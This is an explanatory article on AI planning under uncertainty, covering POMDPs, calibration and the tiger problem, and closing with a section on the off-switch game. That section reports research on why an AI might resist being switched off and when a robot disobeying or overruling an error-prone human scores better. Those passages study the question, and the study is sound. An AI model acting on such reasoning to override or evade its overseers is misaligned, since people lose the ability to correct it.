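# When AI agents should act, look further or defer: planning on calibrated confidence

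## Beliefs, conditional plans, calibration and deferral

Planning under uncertainty is a branch of artificial intelligence and decision theory that studies how to choose actions when some relevant facts can't be observed. The agent making the choice may be a person, a robot or a computer program. It can act on the information it has, use time or other resources to find out more, or defer, leaving the decision to a person or another system. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and how reliable the agent's estimate of its own chances is.

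Suppose a customer tells a flight-booking program that she has to be in Denver for a meeting on Friday, and the program finds a cheap, non-refundable ticket that lands on Friday at eleven. It could buy the ticket now, check her calendar for the time of the meeting, or ask her. The wrong ticket would waste several hundred dollars. Checking the calendar takes a second, and asking takes a little of her patience, or more if the program asks about everything. *Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar flight-booking agent as its main example. It argues that early uncertainty should lead the agent to ask and search, and that the answers can then justify a confident purchase.

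### States, beliefs and plans

The *state* is the set of facts that determine what the agent's actions will do, such as when the meeting starts, whether the customer would fly on Thursday night, and whether the seat is still free. An *observation* is what the agent sees of the state, such as a calendar entry or a reply from the customer. Because observations can be misleading (the calendar may be out of date, for example), the agent works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states.

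An agent that keeps a whole probability distribution, rather than a simpler best guess, retains information it may need to choose its next step. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. If it recorded only "fourth floor", it would lose what matters most for its next step, which is that the seventh floor is a serious possibility and a sign on the wall might settle the question.

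The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. After every observation, the agent updates its belief by the rules of probability. The model has no separate category for looking because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, actions generally both change the world and provide information. For example, asking the way also delays the robot, and driving on may end in a crash that shows it the corridor was a dead end.

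A *fixed plan* is a list of actions to carry out in order. A *conditional plan* branches, so the next action depends on what the agent has observed. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) defines it as a tree with an action at each node and one branch for each possible observation. For the Denver trip, a short conditional plan would be: open the calendar; if the meeting starts in the afternoon, buy the ticket; if it starts in the morning, search for flights on Thursday evening; if the calendar shows no meeting, ask. The program can start without knowing the meeting time, as long as the plan puts the purchase below the branch that depends on it.

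With two possible observations after every action, a complete conditional plan has 1,023 action nodes for ten steps and more than a million for twenty. Brafman and Shani therefore never write out the whole tree. Their planner picks one state that might be the true one, plans as if every observation will match that state, and replans when one doesn't. It represents its belief as a set of possible states, without probabilities. In their running example, two monsters hide on a small grid, each in one of two squares, so the set starts with four states. A set is enough if the plan must be safe in every state that remains possible. But an agent needs roughly accurate probabilities to weigh a small risk against the burden of asking a question.

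A textbook POMDP assumes that the agent has a correct model of the world and of its own sensors, which few agents outside textbooks have. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief the agent computes from this model therefore gives the true probabilities of the states.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its state estimate, answer or plan being right. Confidence can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches frequency. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of many claims together, so one failed booking that the agent was 80% confident would succeed is no evidence against it. *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score ranks right cases above wrong ones, regardless of the exact numbers.

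Three measures are in common use:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct claims, taken over groups of claims with similar confidence and weighted by the size of each group.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right claim counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0; it reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better.
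- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a right case picked at random has a higher score than a wrong case picked at random, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose that a program proposes 100 bookings, of which 85 are right, and that two different methods score them.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
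| Confidence on the 85 right bookings | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Confidence on the 15 wrong bookings | 0.85 | 0.992 |
| ECE (one group per distinct score) | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.128 | 0.148 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying the wrong bookings. Score B ranks every right booking above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated, since it assigns 99.2% confidence to bookings that are all wrong. A has the better Brier score, so choosing by Brier score would be a mistake for anyone who wanted to find the fifteen wrong bookings.

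A model can be well calibrated even if it knows nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that a model with no knowledge of a language can score zero on their measure of miscalibration by giving every possible string the same probability. A well-calibrated system's confidence therefore may not distinguish one case from another.

### When to act, stop or ask

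Let p be the true probability that the agent's belief about the right action is correct. If the agent acts and the belief is right, it gains G. If the belief is wrong, it loses L. Stopping yields 0. There may also be a helper who always knows the right action and charges c, so that asking yields G − c. The expected result of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L = p(G + L) − L.

Acting beats stopping when this is above 0:

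p > L/(G + L).

Acting beats asking when it is above G − c:

p > 1 − c/(G + L).

With G = 10, L = 100 and c = 1, the thresholds are 0.909 and 0.991. An agent with a 95% chance of being right should act if its only alternative is to stop, because acting has an expected value of 4.5. If it can reach the helper, it should ask, because asking is worth 9. Asking is better than stopping whenever c is less than G, so an agent that can ask should act without asking only if its confidence is above the second threshold.

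A helper can also be wrong. If the helper is right with probability h, and a wrong answer does the same damage as a wrong action, the second threshold drops to h − c/(G + L). A helper who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.991 to 0.941. At 90%, asking has an expected value of −2, which is worse than taking no action.

The first threshold also explains why language models often guess instead of admitting they don't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of these models give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". L and the threshold are then both 0, so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. They want existing benchmarks to change their scoring. Deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the other scores unchanged, would move the threshold to t.

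An agent that sometimes declines to answer behaves as if it had a confidence threshold, even if nobody set one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this threshold for Gemma 27B, a language model from Google, at 38.6%, the confidence at which the model is as likely to decline as to answer. By the first rule, that threshold would suit a setting in which a wrong answer does about 0.63 times as much harm as a right one does good. Most people would want a much higher threshold for an agent that can spend their money. Naming a threshold in the prompt shifted the model's behavior, but the model gave its own confidence too little weight, so one extra point of confidence offset only about two thirds of a point of threshold.

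Thresholds of this kind go back to work on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, C. K. Chow (1957) treated the reading of worn or badly printed type as a problem in statistical decision theory. He weighted each possible consequence in advance and minimized the expected loss. He also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate, where rejecting a character means declining to name it. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error and rejection probabilities.

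The rule now called Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states it more generally as rejecting when the expected loss from predicting is at least the cost of rejecting. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold to a ratio of two cost differences: how much more a rejection costs than a right answer, divided by how much more a wrong answer costs than a right one. This ratio is the highest acceptable probability of error. If being correct has a cost of −G and an error has a cost of L, the ratio is G/(G + L) when rejecting means stopping, at a cost of 0, and c/(G + L) when it means asking, at a cost of −(G − c). Subtracting each ratio from 1 gives the two thresholds above, so stopping and asking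 follow the same rule with different costs of rejecting.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

The derivation used the true probability p, but an agent has only its own estimate to put in the formula. Suppose it reports 0.995 when the true probability is 0.85. Its estimate is above the threshold of 0.991, so it acts alone, expecting a payoff of 9.45. Its actual average payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Asking would have yielded 9, so overconfidence lowers its average payoff by 15.5 per decision.

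The opposite error loses much less in this example. An agent that asks when it should have acted loses at most c, which is 1 here, whereas one that acts when it should have asked loses (1 − p)(G + L) − c, which grows with the stakes. The comparison assumes that c is constant, but a customer who has answered forty needless questions may mind the forty-first more, or stop reading them.

Miscalibration often does no harm, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent that reports 0.97 when the true probability is 0.85 is badly overconfident, but if it has a helper, it still asks and loses nothing by the error. Without a helper, the threshold for acting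 is 0.909, which lies between the true probability and the reported one, so the agent acts when it should have stopped and loses 6.5.

Under the 0.991 rule, Score A in the table leads the program to ask about all 100 bookings, for an average of 9. Score B leads it to buy all 100, for an average of −6.5. But Score B contains better information, so a new threshold can repair its result. With a threshold of 0.995, the program buys the 85 good tickets and asks about the 15 bad ones, for an average of 9.85. Finding that threshold requires a record of past bookings and how they turned out.

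In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field that grew out of Chow's work, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) reach the same conclusion in general terms. An accurate ranking is often enough for a rejector that uses a threshold, and the threshold should be tuned. They consider Chow's rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, and prefer to choose the threshold from the costs and the measured rates of true and false positives. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The expected-cost argument still holds, but it does not justify treating an estimate as the true probability.

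Separate thresholds also help when confidence is more reliable for some tasks than for others. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold assumes confidence is equally reliable everywhere. A booking program might be well calibrated on domestic return trips but very overconfident on trips that need a visa. If visa trips are rare, the program's overall ECE can still be good, even though mistakes on those trips may do the most harm.

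### What more looking can settle

Besides acting, stopping or asking, the agent can often look for information itself. The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it, and looking is worthwhile only when that gain exceeds the time and other resources it takes. This requires uncertainty that the observation can reduce. The agent can probably find the time of the Denver meeting in the calendar, but it can learn little or nothing today about whether a storm will close the airport three weeks from now. The customer doesn't know either, so asking her won't help predict the storm, though she may still be the right person to decide whether to take the risk.

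For machine-learning systems, "more looking" can mean training on more examples or observing the case at hand further, and these reduce different kinds of uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for rejecting a case. *Ambiguity* arises when the available inputs do not determine the answer, or when the type of model cannot represent the true relation between them. More training examples of the same sort will not fix either problem. *Novelty* arises when a case is unlike anything in the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) draws the same distinction and attributes novelty to regions with little or no training data, which more examples could fill.

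Asking a question can sometimes resolve ambiguity that no amount of training can remove. For example, a booking agent can't learn from past bookings when a particular customer's meeting starts, but it can ask her. Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on which observations the agent can make.

Novel cases pose a different problem because the usual confidence score may not reflect their novelty. Many standard classifiers learn only how answers depend on inputs, and Hendrickx and colleagues explain that such models cannot detect whether a new case is unlike the training data. High confidence from one of these models is therefore not evidence that the case is familiar.

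Oh and colleagues apply the distinction to the individual steps of a language-model agent. In their airline example, reading a reservation or asking the customer can reduce uncertainty, further thinking adds no outside information, and booking or cancelling a flight commits the agent to an outcome. They contend that agents that interact tend to get better results, while agents that reason alone often end up more confident. If so, rising confidence during a long stretch of reasoning is a poor sign that it is time to act. Their proposal is conceptual, with implementation left to future work, and it assumes that observations are reliable.

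They also name a problem that they cannot solve. High uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent does not know the right action, or that several actions are equally right. If two flights would suit the customer equally well, a program may give each a probability of 50%. A prediction set, which is a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a stated probability, would list both. The numbers would look the same if one of the flights were a disaster. Asking the customer wastes c if both flights are suitable, but may save L if one is not.

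## The tiger problem: how long to listen before opening a door

In the flight example, one reliable answer from the customer could resolve the agent's uncertainty. Many observations are less reliable, and an agent that depends on them must decide how many to collect before it acts. The tiger problem is the standard textbook exercise for this decision. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) presented it as a modified version of a classic puzzle, and Kaelbling and colleagues analyzed it in more detail in 1998.

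An agent faces two closed doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other a large reward, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. Before choosing, it can listen as often as it likes, losing 1 point each time. It hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time and from the wrong side 15% of the time.

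### The model and the belief update

A POMDP has six parts, and the tiger problem is small enough to write them all out.

| Part | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|
| States (S) | Tiger on the left; tiger on the right |
| Actions (A) | Open left; open right; listen |
| Transitions (T) | Listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door ends the round and puts the tiger behind a random door |
| Rewards (R) | +10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger's door, −1 for listening |
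| Observations (Ω) | Growl on the left; growl on the right |
| Observation probabilities (O) | After listening, 0.85 for the correct side; after opening a door, 0.5 for each side |

After taking action a and observing o, the agent computes its new belief b′ from its old belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum, taken over all old states s, carries the old belief through whatever the action did to the world. The factor O then favors the states that made the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so here the sum is just the old belief. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left and the agent hears a growl on the left, then

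b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b)).

One growl raises the agent's belief that the tiger is on that side from 0.5 to 0.85. A second growl from the same side raises it to 0.970, and a third to 0.995. Each growl on the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl on the right divides them by the same number. The agent's belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is the difference between the two counts. Ten growls on the left and eight on the right leave the agent with the same belief as two on the left and none on the right.

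### A single round

In the simplest version, the agent listens as long as it wants, then opens a door, and the game ends. There is no discounting, so a reward counts the same however late it comes. Since the two sides are symmetric, the agent only has to choose the lead d at which to stop listening.

Let P be the belief at that lead. The agent's model of its hearing is correct in this version, so P is also the chance that it opens the safe door. The expected payoff at the door is 10P − 100(1 − P), or 110P − 100.

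On average, each growl moves the lead 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 toward the tiger's true side. When the agent stops, the lead is d on the true side with probability P and d on the wrong side with probability 1 − P, so its average is d(2P − 1) toward the true side. Dividing this by the average movement per growl gives the expected number of growls, d(2P − 1)/0.7.

| Lead at which the agent opens | Belief | Expected growls | Expected payoff at the door | Net value |
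|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | −45.00 | −45.00 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 1.00 | −6.50 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 2.68 | 6.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 4.24 | 9.40 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 5.70 | 9.89 | 4.19 |

The best rule is to wait for a lead of three growls. Raising the lead from two to three adds 2.72 to the payoff at the door and takes 1.55 more growls on average, while raising it from three to four adds only 0.49 and takes 1.46 more.

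A quick calculation also shows that the agent should stop at three. Its expected payoff at that point is 9.40, and the most it could get from any door is 10. Even a perfect sensor would add only 0.60, which is less than the payoff the agent loses by listening again.

### Rounds that repeat

In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, opening a door starts a new round, and the game never ends. The agent discounts the future by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal rule is to listen until one side has a lead of two. Hahsler and Kamalzadeh get the same rule with γ = 0.75 in *pomdp*, a guide to a software package for solving such problems.

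Discounting is one reason to open sooner. With γ = 0.75, each step of waiting reduces the value of all later rewards by a quarter. Based on the values in Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's solution, opening at a lead of two is worth 8.13, while listening once more and then continuing optimally is worth 6.25.

Repetition is a second reason, and it applies even without discounting. Each extra listen delays the next round. If the agent opens at a lead of two, a round takes 3.68 steps on average, including the opening, and earns 3.99, or 1.08 per step. At a lead of three, a round earns more but takes 5.24 steps, so the agent earns only 0.98 per step. An agent that will play forever should therefore accept a 3% chance of meeting the tiger in each round, a risk that an agent playing only once should not take. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest that average reward is probably the better objective for many problems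 without a natural end.

The stopping rule also depends on the payoffs and the quality of the sensor. Cassandra and colleagues find that as the tiger becomes less dangerous, the best strategy is to listen only once, and eventually not to listen at all. In the 1998 solution, an agent whose hearing is right only 65% of the time waits for a lead of five before opening a door. By my formula, that lead gives a belief of 0.957, slightly less than the 0.970 at which the agent with better hearing opens a door.

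Kaelbling and colleagues turn the solution into a graph in which each node names an action and each arrow names an observation. For a lead of two, the graph has five nodes: three for listening and one for opening each door. An agent that follows the graph only keeps track of its current node, so it doesn't have to compute any of these probabilities while it plays. The planner built the required confidence into the graph on the assumption that hearing is 85% accurate, and the graph doesn't change if hearing later gets worse.

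### An agent that overrates its hearing

Cassandra and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded according to its beliefs can't gain reward by purposely deluding itself that it is in a good state, because of how the belief update works. This protection depends on a correct model of the sensor.

Suppose the agent plays a single round and believes its hearing is 99.5% accurate, when it is really 85% accurate. After one growl its belief is 0.995, about the same as an accurate agent's belief at a lead of three. By its own estimate, perfect knowledge would add only 0.55 to its payoff, less than the 1 point deducted for listening again, so it opens a door. It faces the same odds and stakes at the door as the earlier overconfident agent, which expected 9.45 and got −6.5. With 1 point deducted for the first listen, this agent expects 8.45 and gets −7.5 on average, which is 12.66 worse than the best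 rule.

Smaller errors do much less damage. The table shows the results of a single round when the true accuracy is 85% and the agent picks the best rule for the accuracy it assumes.

| Believed accuracy | Lead at which it opens | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4 | −9.80 | 4.19 |
| 85% | 3 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 95% | 2 | 7.49 | 3.99 |
| 99.5% | 1 | 8.45 | −7.50 |

The agent that believes listening is 95% accurate scores 1.17 points less than the best rule, and the one that believes it is 65% accurate scores 0.97 less. But the second agent expects to lose almost 10 points, so it would leave without playing if it could. It would then miss out on the full 5.16 points that the best rule earns on average, because of its underconfidence.

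An agent can test its hearing before it opens any doors by checking how often two growls in the same round disagree. They disagree 25.5% of the time if its accuracy is 85%, but only 1% of the time if it is 99.5%. In twenty pairs, the overconfident agent would expect almost no disagreements but hear about five. The test would reduce its reward by 40, roughly as much as its mistake does in three rounds.

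This test works only if the errors are independent, as the belief update assumes. Suppose that an echo sometimes makes every growl in a round seem to come from the wrong side, so the growls in a round always agree. An agent that waits for a lead of three hears three growls and reaches a belief of 0.995, but its chance of being right is still 0.85. Its average result is −9.5, which is worse than opening after the first growl. It could discover this error only by recording which doors had tigers behind them.

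### What another observation is worth

The comparison between opening and listening is an example of a general calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues cite Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) for the value of information. Let U(a, b) be the expected payoff of action a under belief b, and let b_o be the belief after observation o. The value of the observation, before subtracting its cost, is

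VOI = Σ Pr(o) max U(a, b_o) − max U(a, b),

where the sum is over the possible observations and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the expected payoff of choosing after the observation, and the second is the payoff of choosing now.

This value is never negative, since the agent could always ignore the observation and do what it would have done without it. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. The proof uses the agent's own probabilities, so it offers no guarantee when those probabilities are wrong.

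The value is zero if the same action, a*, is best after every possible observation. The first term is then the average of U(a*, b_o) over the observations, which equals U(a*, b) because the updated beliefs average out to the original belief. The agent gets the same expected payoff by choosing a* now, so it gains nothing by waiting.

At a lead of two in the single-round game, opening is worth 6.68. Suppose the agent could listen once more but would then have to open a door. The growl would have a 0.829 probability of matching the lead, which would raise the value of opening to 9.40. It would have a 0.171 probability of pointing to the other door, which would lower the belief to 0.85. The original door would still be the better choice, but opening it would be worth −6.5. Since the agent would open the same door in either case, the average value is 6.68, the same as opening at once.

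If the agent may go on listening, the same growl has a positive value. When the growl disagrees and cuts the lead to one, the agent now listens again, which is worth 6.16 instead of the −6.5 from opening a door. The average rises to 8.84, so the growl is worth 2.17, more than the penalty of 1 for listening.

Looking only one observation ahead can therefore make an agent stop too soon. Suppose it could also walk away for a payoff of 0. After a single growl, opening either door has a negative expected value, so the agent would walk away whatever it heard, and the growl would be worth nothing. But two growls agree 74.5% of the time, and opening the safer door then has an expected value of 6.68. Hearing both growls therefore adds 4.98 to the expected payoff, before subtracting 2 for listening twice, but an agent that valued each growl separately would never start listening.

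### When a plan should branch

A plan needs a branch after an observation only if some later action should depend on what the agent observes. The next action may be the same on both branches. After the first growl, for example, the agent listens again whichever side the growl came from, but it has to remember the side to choose a door later. The branch is worthwhile if the expected gain from later choices is greater than the combined penalties for observing and for adding a branch to the plan.

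Planners may need to limit branches for reasons unrelated to the sensor. In *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, Meuleau and Smith (2003) use the example of daily plans for a Mars rover. Scientists and operators have to understand and modify each plan. They also have limited time to simulate it with detailed models of energy use, temperature and terrain, and the rover has limited storage and bandwidth. Meuleau and Smith therefore look for the best plan with at most k branch points. With k = 0, the plan is a fixed sequence of actions. They consider limiting branch points across the whole plan or along each path through it, as well as plans with one main line and simple side branches.

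They test their method on a milder tiger problem, in which opening the safe door gives a reward of 6 and opening the tiger's door gives −10. Without branches, the best plan is to listen at every step, because listening gives −1 and opening a random door gives −2 on average. With one branch, the plan can listen and then open the door away from the growl, which is worth 2.6 over two steps, compared with −2 for listening twice.

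With the original payoffs, the first branch point doesn't help. In a three-step game, an agent allowed only one branch point per path can use only one growl. Its belief then never gets above 0.85, so the best it can do is listen three times, which is worth −3. With two branch points per path, it can listen twice, then open a door if the growls agree or listen again if they don't. That plan is worth 2.72. A planner that added branch points one at a time and stopped when the next one brought no improvement would miss it.

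Meuleau and Smith's algorithm avoids this by solving a separate copy of the planning problem for each number of branches left. In each copy, ordinary actions give the agent no usable observation. A special action lets it observe and branch, and moves it to a copy with fewer branches left. The algorithm first solves the copy with no branches left, then uses that solution to solve the copy with one, and so on.

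Each extra branch adds work because the planner also has to decide where the remaining branches should go. If k is the limit for the whole plan and there are |Ω| possible observations, the first branch point leaves k − 1 others to distribute among |Ω| branches. The number of ways to do this is

(|Ω| + k − 2)! / ((|Ω| − 1)! (k − 1)!).

With eight possible observations, as in one of Meuleau and Smith's maze problems, there are 8 ways to distribute the remaining branches for k = 2, 36 for k = 3 and 120 for k = 4. The planner must consider these at every step and for every belief that matters. If each branch point has only two exits, there are only k ways to distribute the remaining branches, but the planner then has to decide which observations to group together. Meuleau and Smith count 254 such groupings for eight observations. If the observations are numbers, such as battery readings, the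 planner can consider only groupings that split them at a threshold, which leaves seven.

The algorithm was much faster than checking every possible plan on the tiger and maze problems, but slower on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent could reach only a small part of the grid in a short plan, while the algorithm also computed values for beliefs the agent could never reach.

### Why exact planning becomes intractable

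Without a limit on branches, the number of possible plans grows even faster. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so there are 3 possible plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, 14,348,907 for four and more than 600 trillion for five.

Exact algorithms avoid most of this work by discarding plans that are not the best for any belief. A plan's expected value is a straight-line function of the belief, because it is the average of the plan's values with the tiger on the left and on the right, weighted by the probability of each. The optimal value at any belief is given by the highest line there. In the two-step tiger problem, only five of the 27 plans are the best for some belief, so an algorithm can discard the other 22 before it considers three steps.

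Kaelbling and colleagues use a method they call the witness algorithm. It starts with a small set of plans and searches for a belief at which some other plan would do better. Such a belief is a "witness" that the set is incomplete. The algorithm adds the best plan for that belief and repeats the search until it finds no more witnesses. This works well when few plans are worth keeping, but in some problems that number grows exponentially. The largest problem the group tried in 1994 had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and took just under half an hour. In 1998 they concluded from earlier experiments that the algorithm became impractical beyond about fifteen states and fifteen observations.

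A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty entirely. Cassandra and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP with a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, although nobody has proved it. The result concerns the worst case, so particular problems, including the tiger problem, can still be easy.

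### Replanning after each step

An agent that can't compute a complete plan in advance can choose one action at a time. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) describes this as replacing one long computation before the agent starts with a short computation after each action. The agent then has to consider only situations it might reach from its current belief.

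They build on Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP). This method samples a possible state from the current belief and simulates a sequence of actions and observations from that state. It repeats this many times and records the results in a tree. At first it tries all the actions, and later it concentrates on those that have done well. When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the method estimates the remaining value with a *rollout*, a quick simulation that follows a simple rule. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average result, observes what happens, and starts again.

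Rollouts can hide the need for information. Suppose the rollout rule in the tiger problem chooses actions that are good in the sampled state. If the sample is "tiger on the left", the simulated agent opens the right-hand door at once and collects 10. If the sample is "tiger on the right", it opens the other door and also collects 10. The agent therefore estimates that it can expect 10 without listening, although in reality it doesn't know which door to open. Blumenthal and Shani argue that any rollout based on a single state has this weakness. (The QMDP approximation, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, has a similar one.) Their alternative carries a set of possible states through the rollout and removes those that conflict with the simulated observations. An action must be possible in every remaining state, so the rollout may have to gather information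 first.

Replanning works best when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Brafman and Shani prove that an idealized form of their replanner will reach any reachable goal, but only under assumptions about how the states are connected. An agent can usually go back after a wrong turn in a building, but it loses 100 points as soon as it opens the tiger's door.

Replanning doesn't correct an agent's misjudgment of its sensor's accuracy either. POMCP draws its simulated observations from the agent's own model, so an agent that believes its hearing is 99.5% accurate will almost always simulate hearing the growl from the correct door. It will still open a door after the first growl, however often it replans.

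## The off-switch game: deferring when unsure what the human wants

In the tiger problem, the agent knows what every outcome is worth and is unsure only of the tiger's location. An assistant may instead be unsure what an outcome is worth to the person it serves. For example, a booking program may have every detail of a flight but be unsure whether the customer wants the ticket. The customer knows, and can stop the purchase if the program gives her the chance. The off-switch game is a simple model of when the program gains by giving her that chance.

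Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, devised it to study a worry about advanced AI. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. In the game, a robot considers a single action and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
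- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

U is what the action is worth to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The two share a payoff, so the robot aims to do what is best for her.

### Why waiting never loses

Acting is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0, so without the human's help, the robot's best option is worth max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the larger of U and 0, which on average is E[max(U, 0)].

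Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U. If E[U] is positive, the gain over acting is E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that the human prevents.

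As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, this is the value of information again, with the human as the sensor. Her decision shows whether U is positive or negative. Waiting helps only if whether the robot is switched off depends on U. If lightning might turn the robot off instead, and the action went ahead with probability q whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth qE[U], which is never more than max(E[U], 0).

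### How the gain depends on the robot's uncertainty

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The value of waiting for a rational human is then

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point. With a mean of 1, acting at once is worth 1, and the table shows what waiting adds.

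| Standard deviation | Chance that the action does harm | Value of waiting | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 1.000002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.004 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 1.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 1.396 | 0.396 |

If one unit is $100, a booking program with a standard deviation of 1 gains about $8.30 by letting the customer check the purchase. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it gains about 0.02 cents.

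The theorem assumes that asking is free. If asking costs 0.05, or $5, a program that correctly estimates its standard deviation at 1 should still ask, for a net value of 1.033. If it underestimates the standard deviation at 0.25, it buys the ticket without asking and gets 1 on average. It loses only 0.033 because its estimate of the mean is still right. If the true standard deviation is 2, the same underestimate of 0.25 loses 0.346. In both cases the program stops deferring only because it is overconfident, while what the customer knows and wants stays the same.

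Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied a robot that gets a noisy reading of what its customer wants. It produced the most value when the variance in its belief was correct. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that discounts good evidence about its customer is bad at picking an action to propose. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

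### Humans who make mistakes

The proof also assumes a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They model less extreme cases with a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decision approaches a coin toss.

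With a normal belief, the robot breaks even between waiting and its next best option when β = σ²/(2|μ|), because the gains and losses at U and −U then cancel. When the mean is positive, the human at this break-even point errs exactly as often as the robot would by acting alone, so the robot should defer to her only if she errs less often than that. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, the limit is 15.9%, the chance of harm in the table. A robot that believes its standard deviation is 0.25 would overrule anyone who errs more than 0.003% of the time, a standard no human supervisor is likely to meet.

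The limit is stricter if her mistakes are as likely when the stakes are high as when they are low. If the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and her error rate is fixed at ε, waiting is worth 1.083 − 1.167ε. Acting immediately is worth 1, so waiting is better only if ε is below 7.1%. The robot therefore needs to know which mistakes she makes as well as how many. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

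In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at each step, uses the orders to infer what the human values, and decides whether to comply. They prove that blind obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders. With a less rational human, the robot eventually gained more from its autonomy but took longer to learn, because the orders were poorer evidence of what the human valued.

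### Robots with the wrong model

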